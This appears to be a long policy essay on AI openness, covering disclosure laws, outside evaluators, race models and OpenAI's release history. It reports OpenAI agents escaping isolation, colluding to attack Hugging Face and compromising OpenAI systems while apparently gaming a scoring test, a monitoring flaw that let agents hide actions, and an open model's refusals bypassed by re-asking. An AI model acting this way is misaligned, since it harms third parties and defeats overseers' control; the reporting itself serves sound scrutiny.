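The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models to keep technical documents for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Developers who release open models have fewer obligations, unless the models are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. This treats openness as a partial substitute for disclosure, which the low Transparency Index scores of DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba make doubtful. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than others in the index, but Wan and colleagues didn't test whether signing caused the difference.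 More transparent companies may have been more willing to sign.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They generally have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

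A reporting duty covers only the incidents that the law defines. In California, a loss of control counts as critical if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which can be disputed. The United States had no national reporting duty at the time. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said afterwards that he couldn't be sure the attack was unprecedented because companies report such incidents voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

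These laws let officials punish companies that don't disclose enough, so they partly address the fourth step. They do less for the second and third, because a regulator that receives a company's risk report still needs staff who can tell whether the report is right.

### Evaluators inside the company

Another approach is to show a few outsiders what the public can't see. An Interconnects post describes one version, called structured access, in which prescreened people use a model in a secure environment and work independently of its developer. The post presents this as a complement to public transparency, for details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to release.

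In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the idea of embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI had tried something similar that summer. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal systems between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

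Outsiders found several new vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. This is better evidence for outside scrutiny than anything in the Transparency Index, because they found specific faults and the developer acted on them. The faults were in an internal monitoring system, so publishing a model's weights wouldn't have revealed them.

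But the evaluators hadn't verified the patches. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary more than two months after the review ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

Companies legitimately worry that an evaluator could take their secrets to a rival. Banning evaluators from taking code out of the building deals with much of that worry. Letting companies control what evaluators can say about safety is harder to justify, because the public then can't distinguish a clean report from a heavily edited one.

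### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its own account of the attack, and METR published a separate investigation. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it let the investigators use its models for free to analyse the records. They estimated that this would have cost about $400,000.

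METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated test would score them. METR's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Readers could compare OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with an independent one.

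The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to answer questions they had raised and to fill gaps in the data. They learned only on the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Without the return visits, they would have misunderstood an important part of what happened.

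OpenAI also decided what the investigators could examine. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and they looked mostly at the last week. They did not examine how the agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI planned to prevent another incident. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told reporters that the compromise of OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. OpenAI's report covered the full two months, but in less depth, and METR had no mandate to check it. Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some things.

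The investigators also had too many long transcripts to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI models similar to the ones that had misbehaved. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that these models were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express. Publishing all the transcripts would have let more people check the analysis, but it might also have taught others how to carry out such an attack.

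METR acknowledged limits to its independence in its report. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted otherwise. METR also wrote that it knew the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. It stood by its conclusions, but investigators who depend on companies for future invitations have a reason to soften their criticism.

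### Who can act on what they find?

According to The Decoder, METR said after the incident that a full investigation would need to include running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. Open weights would only allow investigators to run the models. For the rest, the company would have to give them access, either voluntarily or because it was forced to.

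Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, argues that if inspectors can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, they can examine AI systems too. The comparison is useful because those inspectors don't depend on a company's goodwill, and some can keep a reactor shut or an aircraft grounded.

Few outsiders have access, computing power and authority together. An academic with an open model has access to the weights, but usually has little computing power and no authority over the developer. METR had OpenAI's internal records and about $400,000 worth of its computing power, but it couldn't order the company to fix anything. A court can fine a company that breaks California's disclosure law, but the law doesn't require companies to get the state's approval before releasing a model. The EU's AI Office comes closest to having all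 three. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It is unclear whether the office has enough skilled staff to use these powers well.

Inspectors could also provide the evidence that each side in the two-developer game needs before it pauses. Published papers and weights can't, because they come from work the company has already finished. An embedded evaluator could see whether a training run was going on that day. If an evaluator at OpenAI had had the right to announce the October restart, OpenAI's competitors could have learned of it the same afternoon instead of three weeks later.

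## Does openness make competition between developers more dangerous?

Published methods help a developer's rivals as well as its critics. The help to rivals was Bostrom's main objection to open AI research in the 2016 paper where he also discussed outside scrutiny.

When developers keep their methods secret, each makes some discoveries that the others lack, and one of them may get well ahead. If they all publish, everyone has the same algorithms and perhaps the same code, so they differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom therefore expected open research to make the race closer at the end, with more developers near the front. He expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of research, and thought the closer race would matter more.

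### Six more months

Bostrom imagines a developer that has finished an advanced AI system except for part of the mechanism that controls it. The developer couldn't have built that part earlier because it depends on the details of the finished system. Designing, building and testing it will take six months. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the developer can do the work and still be first. If the rival is two months behind, it will have its own system four months before the control work is done, and may run it without adequate controls.

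The number of rivals matters as well as the gap. If each nearby rival independently has a 10 percent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one is willing is 10 percent with one rival, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty.

A close race also makes it hard to choose a safer but weaker system. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a big lead could use the slow version until researchers found a way to make it faster or governments agreed to keep the unsafe kind switched off. Without that lead, the developer would lose to a competitor with a faster system.

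Secrecy gives extra time to whichever developer is ahead, but that developer may use it to build new products rather than to work on safety. The objection is therefore strongest when the leader is unusually careful.

### Harder to halt

People proposed openness partly because they thought nobody could halt AI. If Bostrom is right about competition, acting on that belief makes AI harder to halt. An agreement to stop needs the consent of every developer who could continue alone, and open research increases the number of such developers. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of accepting, the chance that all of them accept is 33 percent with five developers, 11 percent with ten and about 1 percent with twenty. Published methods also remain available after an agreement, so a group that breaks it can start from close to the frontier.

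This doesn't trouble someone who is certain that a halt is impossible, although they may still regret losing the chance of a pause. Someone who thinks a halt is merely unlikely should count the lost chance against publishing. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* similarly argued that OpenAI's early published results made it easier to create competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety.

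Bostrom thought publishing had fewer drawbacks while advanced AI was still far off, since early results would probably spread anyway before the final stage. A developer could therefore publish at first and stop later, as Sutskever privately suggested in 2016. But Bostrom pointed out that if a developer can stop publishing whenever it likes, its openness is not a believable promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main attractions of openness. It may also be easier to open a closed project than to close an open one, in which case starting closed leaves more options.

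### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of the choice between speed and safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

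Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake it. The reasoning goes like this:

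1. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff from winning is then about *s* − *d*.
2. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
3. It stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which means that *s* is no more than *d*/*e*.
4. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses the smaller of 1 and *d*/*e*.

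The chance of disaster is then:

| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With hostility at 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could win only by cutting its safety to about 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives it the same payoff, because the leader has a 60 percent chance of success and the second team values the leader's success half as much as its own. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would overtake it.

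If open publication shrinks the lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 80 percent. But sharing may also make the teams less hostile. Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways to build trust, along with joint projects and common aims. If hostility fell from 0.5 to less than about 0.17 at the same time, the chance of disaster would drop below the original 40 percent despite the smaller lead.

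Bostrom similarly argues that a developer that expects to share fully in the benefits of AI even if it loses the race has less reason to put speed before safety. This is mostly an argument for sharing benefits. Companies could do that by owning stock in one another or pledging to distribute the profits, without publishing their methods.

Openness may also increase the number of teams. When capabilities are public, more teams always mean more risk in this model. With hostility at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

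### Is it better not to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams have different amounts of information. In one version of the model, each team knows only its own capability. In another, no team knows even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Hostility 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | Hostility 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 |
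|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on low safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety too. Ignorance removes both reasons. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on how hostile they are and how much capability matters in the race.

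Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance described AI research in 2013 fairly well. Teams knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. It describes 2026 less well, because anyone can test a rival's model soon after its release, so the other two rows are more relevant.

This result is about disclosing capabilities, not methods, so it is separate from the danger of a shrinking lead. A company could publish its test scores without explaining how it achieved them. The result also seems to count against inspections that let rivals check whether a pause is real, but the teams in this model choose their safety levels once, on their own, and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to be safer than the model predicts, and note that secrecy can make trust between teams harder to build.

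The model makes several other strong assumptions. There is one race with one winner. All teams are equally hostile to one another, agree on how dangerous it is to cut safety, and suffer equally from a disaster. Each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. Under these assumptions a tie makes disaster certain, but that result should not be read as a forecast. Real companies also lose customers when their AI systems misbehave, so some safety work is profitable.

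The direction of the effect is more believable than the numbers, because a developer with a rival close behind has less room to be careful in almost any realistic version of the race. The assumption that safety slows development also suggests an exception. If a developer published a method that reduced this slowdown, everyone could be safer at the same speed.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The best-known early attack on OpenAI's openness was Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?*, published within a week of the company's launch. It opens with a parable set in the 1920s, in which a group of elites fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover how to build a bomb from the engine parts of a Model T Ford, though a small mistake will make the bomb blow up half the world. They post the instructions to every household, and within a week the whole world is destroyed.

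Alexander thought OpenAI's founders worried too much about who would use a powerful AI, since it would be a triumph if anyone could control one. He replaced the "Dr. Evil" of their interview with two characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as necessary, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral would win a fair race, and the best hope is that the most talented researchers join Dr. Good and give him a lead. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and run it while Dr. Good is still testing.

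The argument depends on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from weak to superhuman within weeks or months, and on powerful AI being difficult to control. Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy, because many people would then have similar AIs and the main question would be who owned them.

Alexander's case for a hard takeoff was partly about evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to reach nuclear weapons. He suspected that once researchers understood the principles behind an AI as clever as a cow, they might reach human intelligence mostly by simulating more neurons. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, because if intelligence depends mostly on scale, Dr. Amoral needs an enormous computer as well as Dr. Good's notes, and few careless people own one.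 The essay gives Dr. Amoral a supercomputer without explaining how he got it. Hibbard raised the question of computing resources in his reply the following March.

Alexander also argued that the founders' fear of monopoly didn't justify the risk. People once worried that Microsoft would take over the internet, but Apple and Google outcompeted it. Governments can also regulate companies or break them up. A company could escape government control only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to respond, and openness is most dangerous in such a hard takeoff. This argument doesn't cover a company that gains power slowly with a government's help, or a government that uses AI against its own people.

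### Why Alexander worries less now

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, a month after many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights. He now describes himself as neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten. He still doubts that open weights can last, but he doesn't think banning them is worth the effort.

In a note at the end, he explains that he and other early critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet", so they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak and turn anyone who got hold of one into a frontier developer. In 2026, most people who download a model can use it but can't build a better one, because that takes far more computing power than they have.

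That is mostly right, though people can improve some models cheaply. A commenter on *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, a 2025 essay about forecasts that leave out open models, gave the example of a small model, poor at nearly everything, that became competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics after about $4,500 of extra training. This is one narrow skill, far from superintelligence, but it means a model can still be improved after its release.

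Alexander's explanation is also a better answer to his own old worry than to Bostrom's. It gives a good reason to think that a careless person with a laptop won't build the first superintelligence. But a careless company with its own data centre might lack only its rival's methods, and publishing them would still shrink the leader's advantage over the few developers who can afford to use them.

His essay gives two further reasons for not worrying about takeover by open models. The first is that nobody knows how to align closed models either, so open models don't undo an existing solution. The second is that if companies did learn to align their own models, they would have about six months to prepare before open models caught up, and they would have the stronger AIs to help them.

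He worries more about people misusing open models for hacking or biological attacks. But he expects governments to react strongly to the first serious incident, and he thinks early incidents will be small. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and AI will probably make them twice as destructive before it makes them a thousand times as destructive. He accepts that this expectation could fail if AI improves so fast that nobody attempts an attack between those two points. A superintelligence, by contrast, would hide its intentions until it could win, so people couldn't wait for a warning. His neutrality therefore depends on warnings arriving while there is still time to act, and a ban after the first attack wouldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

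### The danger of a few owners

The case for openness is stronger than Alexander's jokes about Microsoft suggest. Secrecy might help a careful company solve the control problem, but it might then leave that company with more power than any government. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that people who work on AI safety disagreed about openness, and wrote that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values.

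By 2026 this fear was less hypothetical. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy that let Anthropic silently make its product's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thinks the deeper problem was that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He points out that training a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so universities can hardly work on systems that grew out of their own research. Ben Brooks's *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they can't inspect, change or control.

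Konwinski compares AI with the internet, which might have become a closed network run by telephone companies if engineers hadn't made its basic protocols open. He thinks the same choice is available for AI. He wants a well-funded research commons, shared by universities, companies and the public, where scientists could use frontier models without joining a private company. This would spread power without giving every discovery to everyone, but it would also add a strong new developer to the race. He admits that the commons couldn't match the biggest companies' budgets.

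Bostrom's paper also contains an argument for sharing. If advanced AI creates enormous wealth, getting a small share instead of nothing would matter far more to most people than getting a large share instead of a small one. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might therefore accept a closer race in return for a wider distribution of the benefits. They also have a reason to want AI sooner, because almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about avoiding extinction, and Bostrom thinks openness about science and code looks worse to them. Some of the disagreement about openness is therefore about whose interests count, which better evidence about competition wouldn't settle.

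In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom shows why secrecy favours large organisations. Suppose that building AI needs *k* more ideas, and that each researcher finds any particular idea at a rate of *r* a year. If *n* researchers work together for *y* years, the chance that they find all the ideas is (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With a rate of 0.01 a year and ten years of work:

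| Missing ideas | One researcher | Team of 20 | How many times likelier the team is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 86% | 9 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 65% | 750 |

When developers compete in secret, each team has to find all the missing ideas itself, so a large company has an overwhelming advantage. If twenty people share nothing, the chance that at least one of them finds all three ideas is less than 2 percent. If they publish as they go, they have the same 65 percent chance as the company's team. This is perhaps the best argument that openness stops large organisations from controlling the future.

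Bostrom concludes from the calculation that if published research leaves only one idea to find and computers are plentiful, a tiny group might find that idea and take control. If computing power is scarce, openness helps whoever can buy the most of it, usually people and governments that are already powerful. In 2026, frontier models needed enormous data centres, so the second possibility seems closer to the truth. Bostrom calls the calculation too simple to be realistic, and it leaves out, among other things, a shortage of computers.

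### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

If openness produces many AIs of similar strength, they might restrain any one that misbehaves, as Altman hoped in 2015. Bostrom doubted this, pointing out that many competing humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet. Several AIs might likewise compete with one another without protecting people.

AIs built by different developers might share the same faults. If ten AIs each have a 10 percent chance of a serious flaw in their controls, and the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are flawed is one in ten billion. But if all ten inherit their flaws from the same published design, the chance is 10 percent. This weakens the argument for openness, because openness makes it easier for developers to reuse one design instead of inventing their own.

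Even AIs that are sound individually can go wrong when they interact. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as simple trading programs reacted to one another. Advanced AIs could interact in ways much harder to predict. The joint attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is another reason to doubt that similar AIs reliably restrain one another.

Bostrom describes a more hopeful version, in which AIs with different goals compete to serve people, much as companies compete for customers. But companies behave tolerably partly because the state enforces the law. If no state could enforce it on the AIs, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to seek the protection of a stronger power and hope it won. And if having several AIs helped with control, a single developer could build several and make sure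 they were evenly matched.

### Attackers and defenders

A balance between many AIs also fails if attack is much easier than defence. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and devastates the natural environment, while protection against it is prohibitively expensive. The chance that somebody releases it then grows with the number of people who have the technology, however many of them mean well.

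Computer security is a better case for openness because defenders can often fix a flaw once they know about it. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A defender can run an open model on its own computers without sending private data to another company, and the developer can't withdraw the model during an emergency.

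Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, told The Next Web that Delangue's claim was overstated. He said a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

A finding in *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, supports him. In October 2026 its researchers reported that another open model, GLM-5.3, could study security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It used them to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so for a short time it can help them more than the users it is meant to protect. Firefox's developers could reduce the danger by sending out updates sooner, which would have far fewer drawbacks than keeping every flaw secret.

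Attackers can also remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can monitor or ban them when they run it on their own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of two open models in 2026. One, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with that model and about $85 with a closed one, though the closed model usually got further.

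These examples are too few to show which side gains more overall, but they suggest that it depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A browser can update itself overnight and a hospital may need months to update its software, but no such update can protect people from a new virus. Releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws is therefore easier to justify than releasing one that is good at designing biological viruses.

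### How far behind are open models?

AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed systems to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, measured a larger gap than Epoch AI did.

| Who measured it | Date | What they compared | How far open models trailed |
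|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber-attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber-attacks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to questions they can see. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months could be closer to eight. Interconnects criticizes both CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models in a simple standard set-up, without the software the models were trained to work with.

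It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in late 2025 that it had narrowed over two years, and in AISI's cyber tests the gap was smaller in 2026 than in most of 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months. But those tests compared open models with closed ones from before April 2026, when two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. UK AISI and CAISI's joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a leading open model released in July, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

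A gap of four to eight months is about as long as the extra control work in Bostrom's example would take. If every closed developer stopped for six months and open developers kept up their pace, a four-month gap would become a two-month lead for the open models, and an eight-month gap would shrink to two months. The open developers would probably slow down too, because they learn from the closed models. Closed developers also threaten one another, since a leading company's closest rival is usually another closed company.

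*It Is Untenable* argues that open models may be especially dangerous during a slowdown. A slowdown might stop frontier companies from losing control of their AIs, but it would also give terrorists more time with open models before anyone had built a superintelligence that could stop them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the essay criticises, replied that open models would hardly matter if AI were improving very fast. By the time an open model could help design a terrible weapon, far stronger AIs would probably be able to detect the plot or limit the damage. He said he wasn't confident about this, and his argument assumes that the stronger AIs would act in our interests.

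People who disagree about this are mostly describing different futures. Open models that trail the leading companies by six months are far behind when progress is fast, but their developers soon catch up if the leading companies stop. Open models therefore matter most if people manage to slow the leading companies down. A long pause would also have to cover the developers of open models, the best of whom are in China.

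## How open has AI research been since 2016?

Since 2016, the companies with the most capable AI models have published less and less about how they build them. Other developers, especially in China, have released the weights of models only months behind. OpenAI has varied how much it releases, and has usually given both safety and commercial reasons for withholding something.

These reasons would lead to different behaviour. A company mainly afraid of misuse can be expected to withhold whatever would help criminals, let trusted outsiders study it, and release it if it turns out to be harmless. If the main fear is competitors, the company would withhold whatever helps them, even if it is harmless. Many real decisions are consistent with either reason.

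### Money and the Charter

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that researchers couldn't yet build AI because they lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers were less important. By June 2017, he thought 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. A month later he wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of specialised chips from 600 to 5,000 and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". OpenAI published these emails during its legal dispute with Musk and chose them to support its side, but they explain why its leaders decided they needed billions of dollars and a for-profit company. Investors usually want a company to have something its competitors can't get for free, so OpenAI now had a commercial reason for secrecy that it hadn't had in 2015.

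In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop." He thought this security risk might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project later.

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles. It wrote that it still published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. Sutskever had made a similar point privately to his co-founders in 2016. OpenAI also wrote that it would need substantial resources, but didn't give this as a reason to publish less.

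### GPT-2

OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019. The company published a paper about GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of text, but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released a medium version in May, one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

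OpenAI called this a staged release and described it in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). According to the passage that VentureBeat quotes, the company was worried about misuse of the larger versions and planned to use what it learned from each size to decide about the next. In August, OpenAI said it might still change its plan to release the largest model if a research partner found a problem or somebody misused the 774-million-parameter version.

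By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its partners had shown that people could train GPT-2 further to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. The lack of strong evidence of misuse doesn't prove the original worry was mistaken. Criminals may have found GPT-2 too unreliable to be useful, or they may have used it without OpenAI noticing, as the company acknowledged.

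Safety is a better explanation than money for OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, it shared the main ideas with competitors in its paper, and it released the full model four months after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) quotes Britt Paris, a Rutgers University professor who thought OpenAI seemed to be trying to profit from panic about AI. That motive is hard to rule out, because sincere caution would have attracted the same attention.

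Several researchers managed to replicate all or part of GPT-2 that year, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This seems to support step 2, the claim that if one developer abstains, another will go ahead, although the researchers were working from OpenAI's own paper and might have taken much longer without it. At least one of them was also persuaded to abstain. Connor Leahy announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but decided not to after talking to people there.

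### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 in 2020 but kept the weights and sold access instead. As Giansiracusa reports, the company gave three reasons:

1. The income would pay for research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large that few organisations could run them, so a paid service would make them available to smaller ones.
3. OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing or withdrawing access, which it couldn't do after releasing the weights.

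The second reason explains why OpenAI offered the service, but not why it kept the weights private, since it could have offered the service and released the weights too. The third is a real safety benefit, but OpenAI listed money first, and it gave Microsoft exclusive access to the model itself. Fear of misuse could justify sharing a model with one trusted partner, but it doesn't explain why that partner's access should be exclusive.

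OpenAI became much more secretive in March 2023. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware, the computation used to train it, how the company had built the dataset, and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" and safety as reasons. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, said the nearly 100-page report left her with more questions than answers, and that it was hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate.

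We can't tell from the omissions alone which reason mattered more. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with close rivals has to cut back on safety, so hiding methods from competitors could be a safety measure too. Sutskever's explanation is better evidence. Harrison and colleagues report that he said of the market, "it's competitive out there". He also told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change.

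In the same interview, Sutskever said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AGI will be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it. He had already written much the same to the other founders in January 2016, when he defended publishing mainly as a way to recruit people. By 2023, OpenAI no longer needed to publish to attract recruits.

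### OpenAI releases weights again

On 31 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable model, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing more of its research. Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority. He also expected OpenAI's lead to be smaller than in previous years.

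That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained the larger one further to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They reported that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The test was sensible because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

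Competition is the most likely reason OpenAI began releasing open weights again, since nothing had happened to make them safer. Safety still seems to have affected which models it released and how it tested them. Two days after releasing the open models, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private. Safety and competition could both explain that decision, because a weaker open model is less dangerous and takes fewer customers away from GPT-5.

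### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, partly over openness. He had given OpenAI $38 million and said he had done so on condition that it be open source and remain a non-profit. If he did, the gift might have created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he specified. OpenAI replied that his gifts were for general support. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that a gift to a hospital can create a trust if it is for research on a particular disease, but not if it is for the hospital in general (Piedmont Exedra, 2026).

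The judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had earlier refused to block the company's conversion into a for-profit because it was "a toss-up" whether a trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she called the evidence unclear and let the case go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

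At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology. OpenAI's lawyer asked why Musk had made his own AI company a for-profit if he believed AGI needed a non-profit, open-source company. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the defence also cited Altman's statement that OpenAI had publicly removed the words "open source" from its certificate in 2022.

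The jury didn't settle any of this, because on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors decided that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the claim about the trust, so it failed if he knew, or should have known, before August 2021 that he had grounds to sue. The jurors never got past the first question on their form, according to *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

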